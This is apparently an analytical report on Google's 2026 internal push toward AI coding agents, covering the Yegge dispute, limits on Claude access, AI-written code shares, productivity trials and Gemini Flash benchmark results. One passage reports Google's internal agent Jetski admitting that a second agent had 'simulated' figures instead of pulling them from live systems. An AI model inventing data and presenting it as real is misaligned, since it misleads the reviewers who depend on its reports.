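Google's leaders publicly insisted that their engineers had already adopted agents. The argument over this claim began on April 13, when Steve Yegge posted an account of a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Yegge wrote that Google's use of AI looked the same as that of the tractor maker John Deere. He said about 20% of engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use AI, and the other 60% still worked with Cursor or a similar chat tool. The programmer Simon Willison collected the main posts in the argument.

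Yegge also wrote that most of the industry had the same split, so by his figures Google was average. That would still be embarrassing for the company whose researchers invented the transformer, but it is a milder criticism than most of the headlines implied. In a talk that IT Revolution published, Yegge said the Google half of the comparison came entirely from his friend and the John Deere half from someone named Amy. He was comparing two people's impressions of their own companies, and a director's impression of Google could easily be ten points off in either direction.

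Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, gave the first prominent reply, according to *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, a repost of a VentureBeat story. He called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait" and suggested that Yegge's friend do some actual work. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, then said that more than 40,000 software engineers used agents every week. He added that they could use custom models, programs that coordinate several agents, and "virtual SWE teams" (groups of agents that act as software engineers).

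In a follow-up on April 20, Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him independently and broadly confirmed his account, and that they feared exposure if they spoke publicly. Outsiders cannot check these messages. People who agreed with him also had more reason to write than people who didn't, so even many such messages would show little about the average engineer.

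The two sets of figures may both be right, because a weekly user need not be a heavy one. If Yegge's heavy users were the same people as Osmani's weekly users, 40,000 would be 20% of Google's engineers, and Google would have 200,000 of them, more than Alphabet's entire workforce of about 190,000. If Google instead has 60,000 software engineers, Yegge's split gives 12,000 heavy users, 12,000 refusers and 36,000 in between, and Osmani's figure is right if 28,000 of the people in between run an agent at least once a week. The claims contradict each other only if Google has fewer than 50,000 software engineers, since more than 80% of them would then be using agents and fewer than 20% could be refusing.

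Hassabis's reply is harder to defend, because Yegge's friend had also complained about access to Claude, and other reporting soon confirmed that part.

### Who could use Claude

In the VentureBeat account, the friend argued that some Google employees could not use Claude Code because the company regarded it as "the enemy", and that Gemini was not yet good enough to replace it for the most demanding agent work. Within about a week, Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* cited three people who said some DeepMind employees had in recent months received access to Claude for coding. Most of Google could use only the internal Gemini tools.

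Bloomberg's sources described the same divide but gave security as the reason for the ban. The restriction is therefore well supported, but the "enemy" explanation comes only from Yegge's friend. One former employee said that anyone could request an exception by showing a business case. The DeepMind teams using Claude Code included people working on Gemini, open-source models and internal applications. Security would explain keeping private code away from a competitor's model, but it doesn't easily explain giving the Gemini team access, since that team's code must be among the most sensitive at Google.

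Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) reports that when employees raised the unequal access internally, one proposed solution was to take Claude away from everybody. DeepMind objected strongly, and several engineers reportedly threatened to leave. This account is a second-hand summary in an e-commerce newsletter, so its details should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, taking Claude away would have forced some of Google's best engineers to test Gemini on their hardest work, as Brin wanted, but it might also have led them to leave for Anthropic.

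Engineers outside DeepMind might face a usage ranking and an AI goal in their performance reviews, but could meet them only with internal tools that colleagues with a choice often avoided. According to Particle.news, engineers told Business Insider that Claude sometimes worked better for coding than the internal tools. A team that used Claude agents all day would also have been near the bottom of a ranking by Jetski use.

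### What the AI-written shares count

On April 22, two days after the strike team story, Pichai announced that AI now generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval. He called engineers' way of working "truly agentic", with people supervising teams of agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The figure was reported worldwide, often alongside Anthropic's own.

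| Period | Source of the figure | Share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google | 25% | New code generated by AI |
| 2025 | Pichai | About 30% | Code that involved AI assistance |
| Fall 2025 | Pichai, in April 2026 | 50% | New code generated by AI |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | Nearly 100% | Anthropic's code |
| February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi, Google | About 50% | Code that agents wrote and engineers reviewed |
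| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | New code generated by AI and approved by engineers |

Google's figures are hard to compare over time. "Involves assistance" is a looser standard than "generated", since accepting one suggested line counts as assistance. Pichai also dated the 50% figure to the fall of 2025, but Ashkenazi gave about the same figure in February. Either the share stayed flat for several months and then rose 25 points in about ten weeks, Ashkenazi was repeating an old number, or the two were counting different things.

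Even an honest count of AI-written code depends heavily on the method. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, and an engineer deletes 400 of them and adds 200 by hand. AI wrote 83% of all the lines produced (1,000 of 1,200) but only 75% of the lines in the finished change (600 of 800). A company that credits AI with every change an agent worked on would record 100%.

Large mechanical jobs, such as migrations, can also raise AI's share of new code without changing anyone's daily work. If a company adds 100,000 lines of code a month, half of them from AI, and an agent then rewrites another 100,000 lines in a migration, AI's share rises from 50% to 75%. Google does many migrations, and Pichai used one as an example in April. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it went six times faster than before. Migrations probably don't account for the whole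 increase, but nobody outside Google can tell how much they contributed.

The comparison with Anthropic has further problems. Cherny runs Claude Code, so he has an interest in reporting a high number. Anthropic is a much younger company, and its engineers work on newer code. Google's engineers must fit each change into billions of lines of existing software and get it past strict reviewers, which leaves more small corrections for people to make. The gap between 75% and nearly 100% could therefore exist even if Gemini and Claude were equally good. The real gap could also be larger, if Google counts more generously than Anthropic does.

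Other companies' targets are also hard to compare. Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year. Meta's goal was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer committed the same amount of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet that goal with AI writing only about 49% of its code.

Surveys of other developers give lower figures. Respondents to one by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). All of them already used AI at work, so the average across the profession was probably lower.

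People were still citing Google's April figure in late October, when Pichai played down the measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Pichai considered the percentage less relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality. He was right, though the change was also convenient for Google, whose share of AI-written code trailed Anthropic's. As the share approaches 100%, it has less room to reflect improvement. A better agent that writes the same code with half as many mistakes wouldn't change it.

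### Why a high share can mean a small gain

Engineers spend only part of their time writing code. The rest goes to meetings, design, reading other people's code, and waiting for tests or reviewers. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, total output is multiplied by 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). For example, if an engineer spends 30% of the week coding and AI doubles their coding speed, the same work takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of a week, so output rises by about 18%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 43%.

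This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Normal Tech makes the same argument about AI research, where a hundredfold speedup in some parts of the work could speed up overall progress only slightly.

The gain shrinks further if AI makes other parts of the job take longer. If the same engineer spends 20% of the week reviewing colleagues' code, and AI-written changes increase that time by half, the old week's work now takes 0.95 of a week and the gain falls from 18% to about 5%. If reviewing time doubles, the engineer gets less done than before AI.

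Agents can also help with tests, debugging and some reviewing, which raises the fraction of work that AI speeds up above 30%. The formula is still useful for working out what to ask. Pichai's figures from 2025 fit it quite well. He said in a podcast interview that about 30% of Google's code involved AI and that engineering velocity had risen by 10%, though he called velocity tough to measure, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai explains why human coders still have the edge over AI*. If coding takes up 30% of the week, a 10% gain would mean that engineers were coding a little over 40% faster.

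### Trials of developer speed

In a trial reported in 2024, Paradis and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to do one complex programming task with or without three AI features. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Because the assignment was random, the trial is better evidence of AI's effect on speed than any figure for the share of code written by AI. But one task can't show how AI affects a year of work, and the tools predated today's coding agents.

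METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. EconoTimes reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

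These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A developer who has worked on a project for years often knows which line to change, so explaining the problem to a model and checking its answer can take longer than making the change. On an unfamiliar task, the model saves the developer more searching. The tools also differed, and 16 people is a small sample.

In a February 24, 2026 follow-up with newer tools, METR reported tentative signs that AI was now making developers faster, but warned that the way people and tasks entered the study limited the estimate. Developers who rely on agents have reason to avoid a study that forbids agents on some tasks, or to hold back the tasks where agents help most, and either choice would make AI look less useful than it is. Timekeeping had also become unreliable because developers may run several agents at once, and it isn't obvious how to divide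 an hour among them.

Google's larger trial, of Gemini for Google, gave everybody AI, so it couldn't measure what AI added. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research program, DORA, draws on 1,110 written survey answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Open-ended answers like these can only show how engineers feel AI changed their work. DORA warns that a team with fragmented tools will just use AI to produce technical debt faster, meaning code that works today but will need extra work later. The warning is awkward for Google, where five units have overlapping coding tools.

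The best recent evidence from an AI lab is an 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic that ended in October 2026, summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

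METR thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. Yet in January 2026, Cherny said that AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. So even at the company with the highest share, AI may have been writing nearly all the code for a while before it became the main cause of faster progress.

### Whether compulsion helps

Google had at least one decent reason to push its engineers anyway, since using an agent well takes practice. A new user has to learn how much detail to give, when to interrupt, and which jobs aren't worth handing over. An engineer with a deadline may never get through that slow period voluntarily, even if doing so would save time within a month.

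When engineers use AI tools on difficult tasks, Google also gets records it can train its models on, but an engineer who spends an afternoon on such a task sees no benefit that week. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that a company that wins at coding one year gets the raw data it needs to win at model capability the next. On that view, requiring engineers to use the tools makes them contribute to a shared effort to improve Google's models.

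That argument is strongest for the Gemini team, where the people who run into the failures can also fix them. It's weaker for an advertising engineer whose complaints may take months to reach anyone who trains models, and weaker still for a salesperson with a weekly quota for using a note-taking tool.

Engineers can game rankings of AI use by asking Jetski to rename a variable, or by starting an agent on a job and throwing away the result. One Google employee told 404 Media of pressure to inflate estimates of how long projects would have taken without AI. He said he could easily generate 100 tasks with AI, but that finishing the job still required a person and took as long as ever. METR's 2025 trial shows that such estimates can be badly wrong even when nobody is exaggerating. Gaming also undermines the argument about training data, because records of an agent doing pointless work that nobody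 reads are of little use for training Gemini.

AI-written code also burdens the people who review it. On Memegen, Google's internal message board for jokes, a post from May 13 showed the author of an AI-written change dancing as Barbie while the code's reviewers stared into the distance as Oppenheimer. More than 160 employees gave it a thumbs-up. The employee who had complained of inflated estimates said that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code, but that slow tests, builds and human reviews had become the new bottlenecks. The employee added that many colleagues were concluding that Google had built its systems and engineering culture to be stable and deliberately slow.

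Some employees complained about Jetski's honesty. In the screenshot of the report, an employee asks where the numbers came from, and Jetski replies that the second agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. The post got more than 400 upvotes. Other employees joked about AI inventing data fields. A reviewer who can't trust an agent's account of its own work has to check everything, which uses up much of the time the agent saved.

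Memes are a poor sample of opinion because people rarely make them about tools that work. One employee's estimate of hundreds or thousands of anti-AI memes in a year is also small compared with 40,000 weekly users. But the screenshot of invented numbers is direct evidence of a particular failure. A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to criticize its internal tools and uses the feedback to improve them, and that people must stay involved in overseeing the models' work.

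Pressure to favor AI also changed what people worked on. Another employee said that after a lot of back and forth, managers had canceled a testing project and reassigned the employee to one about agents. The employee felt burned out and was applying for jobs elsewhere. If slow testing was one of Google's bottlenecks, canceling testing projects in favor of agents was probably a mistake.

### Not enough computers

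Engineers who wanted to use the tools could not always do so. In April, a former employee told Bloomberg about frequent capacity limits. That summer, The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* repeated the complaint in nearly the same words. Its source may be the same person, so the article doesn't show that the shortage had lasted or grown worse. By then Google had combined most of its developer tools under Antigravity, which would have made them less confusing but would not have added chips to ease the capacity limits.

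On May 18, Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that Google's AI researchers had to wait in line for the company's computers, which is separate evidence that computing was scarce. Google had agreed to share its chips with outside companies, including Anthropic and Meta. An engineer who hit a limit in Jetski was thus competing with Google's researchers and, less directly, with customers who paid for the same kind of chip.

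The shortage also makes the usage rankings harder to interpret. A team might rank low because its engineers distrusted Jetski, because they preferred Claude, or because Jetski was repeatedly unavailable when they tried to use it. A manager who saw only the ranking might assign the same training in all three cases, though it would help only with distrust, if at all.

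## Gemini releases from May to September 2026

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O developer conference on May 19, along with Antigravity 2.0, a new version of its software for working with coding agents. It was the first new Gemini model since the reports about the strike team, and the smaller and cheaper of two planned models. The flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June. The reports had appeared only four weeks before the conference, so the team can't have had much influence on 3.5 Flash unless it began work well before they were published.

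### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google called Gemini 3.5 Flash its "strongest agentic and coding model yet", according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026). It reported 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1,656 Elo points on GDPval-AA, the test of professional work. The second result was more impressive because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, had scored 1,317 on that test three months earlier, in February. That had been 3.1 Pro's worst result against Claude.

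The improvement on Terminal-Bench is harder to measure. Google ran 3.5 Flash itself but took most other models' scores from the public leaderboard, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had 70.3% in the Terminus 2 harness and Claude Opus 4.7 had 66.1%. But in July, Google published a score of 73.8% for 3.1 Pro, which cuts Flash's lead over it from 5.9 points to 2.4. The older Gemini 3 Pro had 74.4% on the leaderboard, so Google may have improved very little on this test since November.

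Outside testers got mixed results. The table combines Vals AI's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, its later runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the DeepSWE scores in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026).

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, run by Vals AI | 67.4% | 67.4% | 68.5% | 73.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Vals AI | 74.2% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
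| DeepSWE, May 2026 | 28% | not given | 54% | 70% |

On command-line tasks, 3.5 Flash was about as good as Anthropic's best public model, but it solved only about half as many tasks as Opus 4.7 on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in existing projects. Google had set up the strike team to get better at this kind of work.

Less frequent self-testing may explain part of the gap. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Shi, of the benchmark's maker Datacurve, reported that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote their own tests in most DeepSWE runs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. DeepSWE neither requires nor forbids writing tests, but an agent that writes them can find and fix mistakes before submitting its work. Shi's comparison didn't include 3.5 Flash, but Google built that model on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*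 (2026), so it may well have also tested its work less often.

The new model wasn't always cheaper to use, either. Google charged less per token for it than for 3.1 Pro, but in Vals AI's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it used ten times as many tokens. It cost $1.19 per task, compared with $0.52 for 3.1 Pro, and solved the same number of tasks. The design company Figma praised the model's balance of speed and quality, while the education company Platzi found it slower and more expensive than earlier versions, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*, a digest of a Bloomberg article.

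### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro did not appear

At a press briefing before I/O, Pichai said that Google was already using 3.5 Pro internally and that it would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). In May, he admitted that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* reports that he blamed the lack of a coding product for developers like those that gave competitors data, much as Kilpatrick had.

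June passed without a release. On July 16, Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google worked on the model's abilities, particularly in coding. The public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier, so "months" must refer to an earlier internal schedule. Summaries of the article differ on how much coding contributed to the delay. Search Engine Journal calls it part of the reason, whereas PYMNTS attributes the delay to the technology as a whole in its headline, *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026).

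Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees, who described frustration and a fear that Google was losing ground. The most specific claim about the model came from only one of them, who said that Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding and that the results were disappointing. Google could not have repeated a full pretraining run in the few weeks before the article appeared, so the new data probably went into midtraining or post-training.

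Other people blamed the way Google was organized. *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, a Chinese-language summary by 杨 for Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of this part of Bloomberg's article. Releasing a model involved many managers because Google had to fit it into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. Several units were still building overlapping coding tools, as Bloomberg had described in April. Former employees said that Brin and others had pushed for faster work on AI coding but that internal factions had got in the way. Some engineers believed on principle that people should write code.

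Duplicate coding tools don't by themselves delay a model, though they can take up researchers and computers that the model needs. The approvals explain a late release more directly, but Google kept releasing Flash models, which presumably went through many of the same approvals.

Yang also relays a likely explanation for the rule that Brin fought in 2025. Google had restricted employees' use of Gemini to write or analyze code because it feared that private code would leak into the training data. If this was the "no list", the reason for it was less strange than Brin made it sound. By the time Google relaxed the rule, it had already missed many chances to experiment internally.

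A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners. The spokesperson also said Google was "productively engaged" with the US government on testing models. This could mean that a government review was delaying 3.5 Pro, though the spokesperson did not say so. Google did not address the claims about coding.

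The Wall Street Journal later gave a different reason for the delay. According to Shao's summary of the Journal's reporting for Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since weak coding could explain why a candidate was too close to Flash. It also means Google could have released a candidate in June but chose to wait. A Pro model costs more to run than Flash, so customers have no reason to choose it unless it is clearly better.

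The Journal also reported that Google had been moving more researcher time and computing power to coding since the beginning of the year, about three months before anyone reported a strike team. This seems to conflict with what two of Reuters' sources said in August, that coding had been short of resources. Both may be right if Reuters' sources were thinking of 2025, or if coding's larger share was still too small.

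On July 21, Google said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be available "as soon as it's ready", and on September 3 its website still listed the model as "coming soon". Google probably never released it. Vals AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, updated on October 1, include a Gemini 4 model and every Flash model from 3.5 to 3.8, but no 3.5 Pro.

### Gemini 3.6 Flash

Five days after Bloomberg's story, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, presumably the upgraded Flash model its spokesperson had mentioned. Google cut the price of output tokens from $9 to $7.50 per million. According to 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4* (2026), it also promised fewer unwanted code edits and 17% fewer output tokens on Artificial Analysis's index.

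Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), reports that the model scored 49% on DeepSWE v1.1, up from 37% for 3.5 Flash and 12% for 3.1 Pro. But in the same table, it scored below all three rivals that Google chose for comparison (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) on DeepSWE, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Luna solved 67% of the DeepSWE tasks and cost less per token than 3.6 Flash.

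In Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 73.8%, against 74.2% for 3.5 Flash, and used 2.56 million tokens per task instead of 1.54 million. These results don't necessarily contradict Google's figure of 17%, which counts only output tokens and comes from a different set of tests. But customers who ran coding agents at the command line may not have seen the savings.

### What changed in Gemini 3.7 Flash

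Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on August 13. In Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the company attributed it to developer feedback and "algorithmic innovations", and set an introductory price of half what 3.6 Flash had originally cost. These rows come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026):

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long tasks in existing projects | 48.6% | 65.3% |
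| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 78.0% | 85.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder, more varied tasks | 5.4% | 14.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Quality of finished code | 34.4% | 43.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 17.0% | 30.4% |
| HLE-Verified | Expert questions in many subjects | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| CharXiv, without tools | Reading complex charts | 85.2% | 84.5% |

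Google's model card for 3.7 Flash suggests that the model shares a pretrained base with 3.6 Flash, but doesn't state this. It describes 3.7 Flash as "based on" 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. If the base is the same, the difference between the two versions shows what later training can achieve on its own.

The phrase "based on" is inconclusive because Google also uses it for the step from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash. Google must have added new data in that step, since the model's knowledge cutoff (the date of its newest training data) moved from January 2025 to March 2026. But the cutoff stayed the same between 3.6 and 3.7, and three weeks is too short for a new pretraining run.

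According to the model card for 3.7 Flash, the model's knowledge reaches March 2026 in some fields but stops at January 2025 in others, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. A model pretrained from scratch on newer data wouldn't have such patchy knowledge. Google most likely kept the original Gemini 3 base, added newer material in midtraining for 3.6 Flash, and then mostly changed the post-training for 3.7.

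The scores fit this explanation. The new version improved a lot on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, but hardly at all on tests of knowledge, charts and video, which depend more on pretraining. The 16.7-point gain on DeepSWE is also too large to be luck. Epoch AI notes that each model attempts all 113 tasks four times in the same harness. Even with one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference would be only about 6.5 points.

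In Vals AI's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 Flash scored 3.7 points higher than 3.6 Flash while using 13% fewer tokens per task, so the gain didn't come simply from working longer. Google reported a gain of 7.8 points on the same benchmark, so the improvement is well supported but its size is less certain.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, less than three weeks later. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model's code name was "Skimaki" and that Google had tested it in Jetski, the internal coding tool. Coders at Google apparently preferred it to Claude Opus, according to Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* (2026). Anonymous insiders made this claim on the eve of the launch, without giving numbers or specifying the version of Opus. Most Google engineers had no access to Claude Code, so few of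 them could have made the comparison at work.

The published scores are better evidence, and the next table shows them for Google's models through the year. Most of Google's figures for 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 come from its launch table, transcribed in Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The SWE-bench Pro scores of the last two Flash models come from Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

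| Model | Released in 2026 | DeepSWE v1.1 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google's figures | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI | Cost per task, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 12% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 70.8% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | 37% | 55.1% | 76.2% | 74.2% | $0.87 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 48.6% | 58.7% | 78.0% | 73.8% | $1.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 65.3% | 60.4% | 85.8% | 77.5% | $1.02 |
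| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 73.7% | 61.6% | 89.4% | 81.3% | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 74.0% | not given | 89.1% | 84.6% | $0.89 |

On DeepSWE, 3.8 Flash matched Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. Shao reports that Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

Google's token prices were less than a sixth of Anthropic's, but Gemini's cost per task was about a fifth of Opus's because Gemini took more steps and produced more tokens. Google's low prices are temporary and will double on January 1, 2027. If nothing else changed, that would raise Gemini's cost to about $4.72 per task, 40% of the cost of Opus. The comparison used Opus at its maximum effort setting. At a lower setting, Opus might have solved slightly fewer tasks for much less money.

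In Vals AI's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.54 per task and Opus cost $0.89, because Gemini used nine times as many tokens. Gemini still finished in about nine minutes, compared with twelve and a half for Opus, because it generates tokens faster. Its lower token prices therefore save money on some jobs but not others.

Google acknowledged the heavier token use in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, writing that the model "works harder" on complex tasks, with extra reasoning steps and repeated tool calls. It advised customers who wanted efficiency to use a lower effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash. Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same token prices, according to Shao. Part of the improvement from 3.7 to 3.8 therefore came from doing more work per task, which is reasonable for a cheap model but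 differs from how the previous release improved.

Google also credited training in cybersecurity, along with agent loops that refined the models. The security training could plausibly have helped, because finding a security flaw requires an agent to follow data through many files, and a computer can often check the result, for instance by testing whether an attack still works after the repair. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and the same skills help with ordinary bugs. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists a score of 71.0% for the security version on Google's internal test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages, up from 58.9% for 3.7 Flash. But Google hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to coding in general.

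Google's figures for its own models don't always agree. Its Cloud guide for developers lists 3.7 Flash at 81.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the model card lists 85.8%. Vals AI measured 77.5%. Different settings could explain the differences. Google claimed a lead of 0.3 points over Opus 5 on that benchmark, which is meaningless given differences this large, and Vals AI had Opus ahead by 3.4 points.

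A bigger reason for doubt is that Google's score on DeepSWE rose sixfold from 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash, while its score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 54.2% to 61.6%. In both tests, an agent has to change code in existing projects. Google may have taught its models to test their own work, which Shi had found the older ones seldom did, and this may help more on DeepSWE. Google may also have trained on many tasks that resemble DeepSWE's, which would raise that score without improving other work as much.

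### The score on a harder test

Google's launch table for Gemini 3.8 Flash used Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of version 3.0, on which 3.7 Flash had scored 14.9%. In the table, 3.8 Flash solved 19.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, Opus 5 scored 53.9%, or about 36 of the 66 tasks on an average run. 3.8 Flash again scored 19.1%, or about 13 tasks, and ranked 17th of 23 models.

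The harness may account for some of that gap. Opus ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models, while Gemini ran in mini-SWE-agent, a plain harness. 3.8 Flash had matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE when both ran in mini-SWE-agent. A better harness would probably have raised Gemini's score, but it's hard to believe it would have added 35 points. A shortage of time is an unlikely cause of the gap, because Terminal-Bench's team found that leading models rarely or never reached the eight-hour limit.

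The difference in subject matter probably matters more. DeepSWE tests only changes to existing software. Terminal-Bench 4.0 takes its tasks from version 3.0, which was designed to cover a much wider range of work. Agents have to produce things like database snapshots, chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. Training that concentrates on software repairs won't necessarily help an agent plan a long, unfamiliar job. Gemini also trailed Opus by 59.0% to 75.4% on OSWorld-2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen, and by 279 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by almost the same margin on the first version of GDPval-AA.

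GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 35.8% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, nearly twice Gemini's share, though it ran in Claude Code. Its full run cost $2,900, compared with $1,800 for Gemini's.

Gemini's cost advantage over Opus on these tasks also shrinks to about 17% when measured per solved task. The full run cost $6,100 for Opus, more than three times as much as for Gemini, but Opus solved almost three times as many tasks. When Gemini's introductory price ends, it will cost more per solved task than Opus, unless Anthropic raises its prices too. People also have to spend time noticing failed attempts and cleaning up after them.

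### Why Flash improved faster than Pro

Google released four Flash models in 106 days and no Pro model. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said this was because Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams could test different approaches at once, Shao reports.

If a trial on Pro took eight times as many chips as a trial on Flash, and one idea in ten worked, the chips needed for 40 Flash trials would yield four improvements on average. The same chips would allow only five Pro trials, with about a 41% chance of finding even one improvement. The eight-to-one ratio is invented, but any large ratio has the same effect, and it matters most in a company where researchers are already waiting in line for computers.

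In his memo of February 2025, Brin had recommended testing ideas on a small model first. Some of the improvements should carry over to larger models, and Google said it looked forward to bringing the innovations behind 3.7 Flash to future models. But this takes time, and meanwhile the next Flash model comes out. If the Journal's sources are right that Google judged Pro candidates by their lead over Flash, each better Flash model made 3.5 Pro harder to release. A version of 3.5 Pro that was ready in June had to beat a Flash model that solved 37% of DeepSWE's tasks, but by September it had to beat one that solved 74%.

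Google had commercial reasons to favor Flash, too. By the second quarter of 2026, customers were sending its models about 22 billion tokens a minute through the API, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and the company said it was still short of computing capacity. A smaller model lets Google serve more of that demand with the same chips. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" series. But favoring Flash hurt Google's standing at the top of the market. Artificial Analysis ranked 3.8 Flash, Google's best model, only tenth on its general index.

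Gemini 4 also made 3.5 Pro less worthwhile. When Google released 3.6 Flash in July, it announced that it had already begun pretraining Gemini 4, its most ambitious run so far, according to 9to5Google. If 3.5 Pro was built on the older base of the Gemini 3 family, as the Flash models seem to be, the chips Google used for it went into a model that Gemini 4 would soon replace.

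## Departures, a wider task for the team and new leadership, June to August 2026

While Google was missing its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, it was losing researchers to the companies it was trying to catch. Within about a week, news broke that four prominent people were leaving, including two who had worked on AI coding.

| Researcher | Work at Google | News of the move | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
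| Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering, co-lead of Gemini | June 17 or 18 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Co-creator of AlphaFold, later worked on AI coding | June 19 | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler | AI coding | June 24 | Anthropic |
| Alexander Pritzel | Pretraining | June 24 | Anthropic |

Shazeer had the most senior role in Gemini and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (newscontroller, 2026) dates his announcement to a Wednesday, which would be June 17, while *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts his exit a day later.

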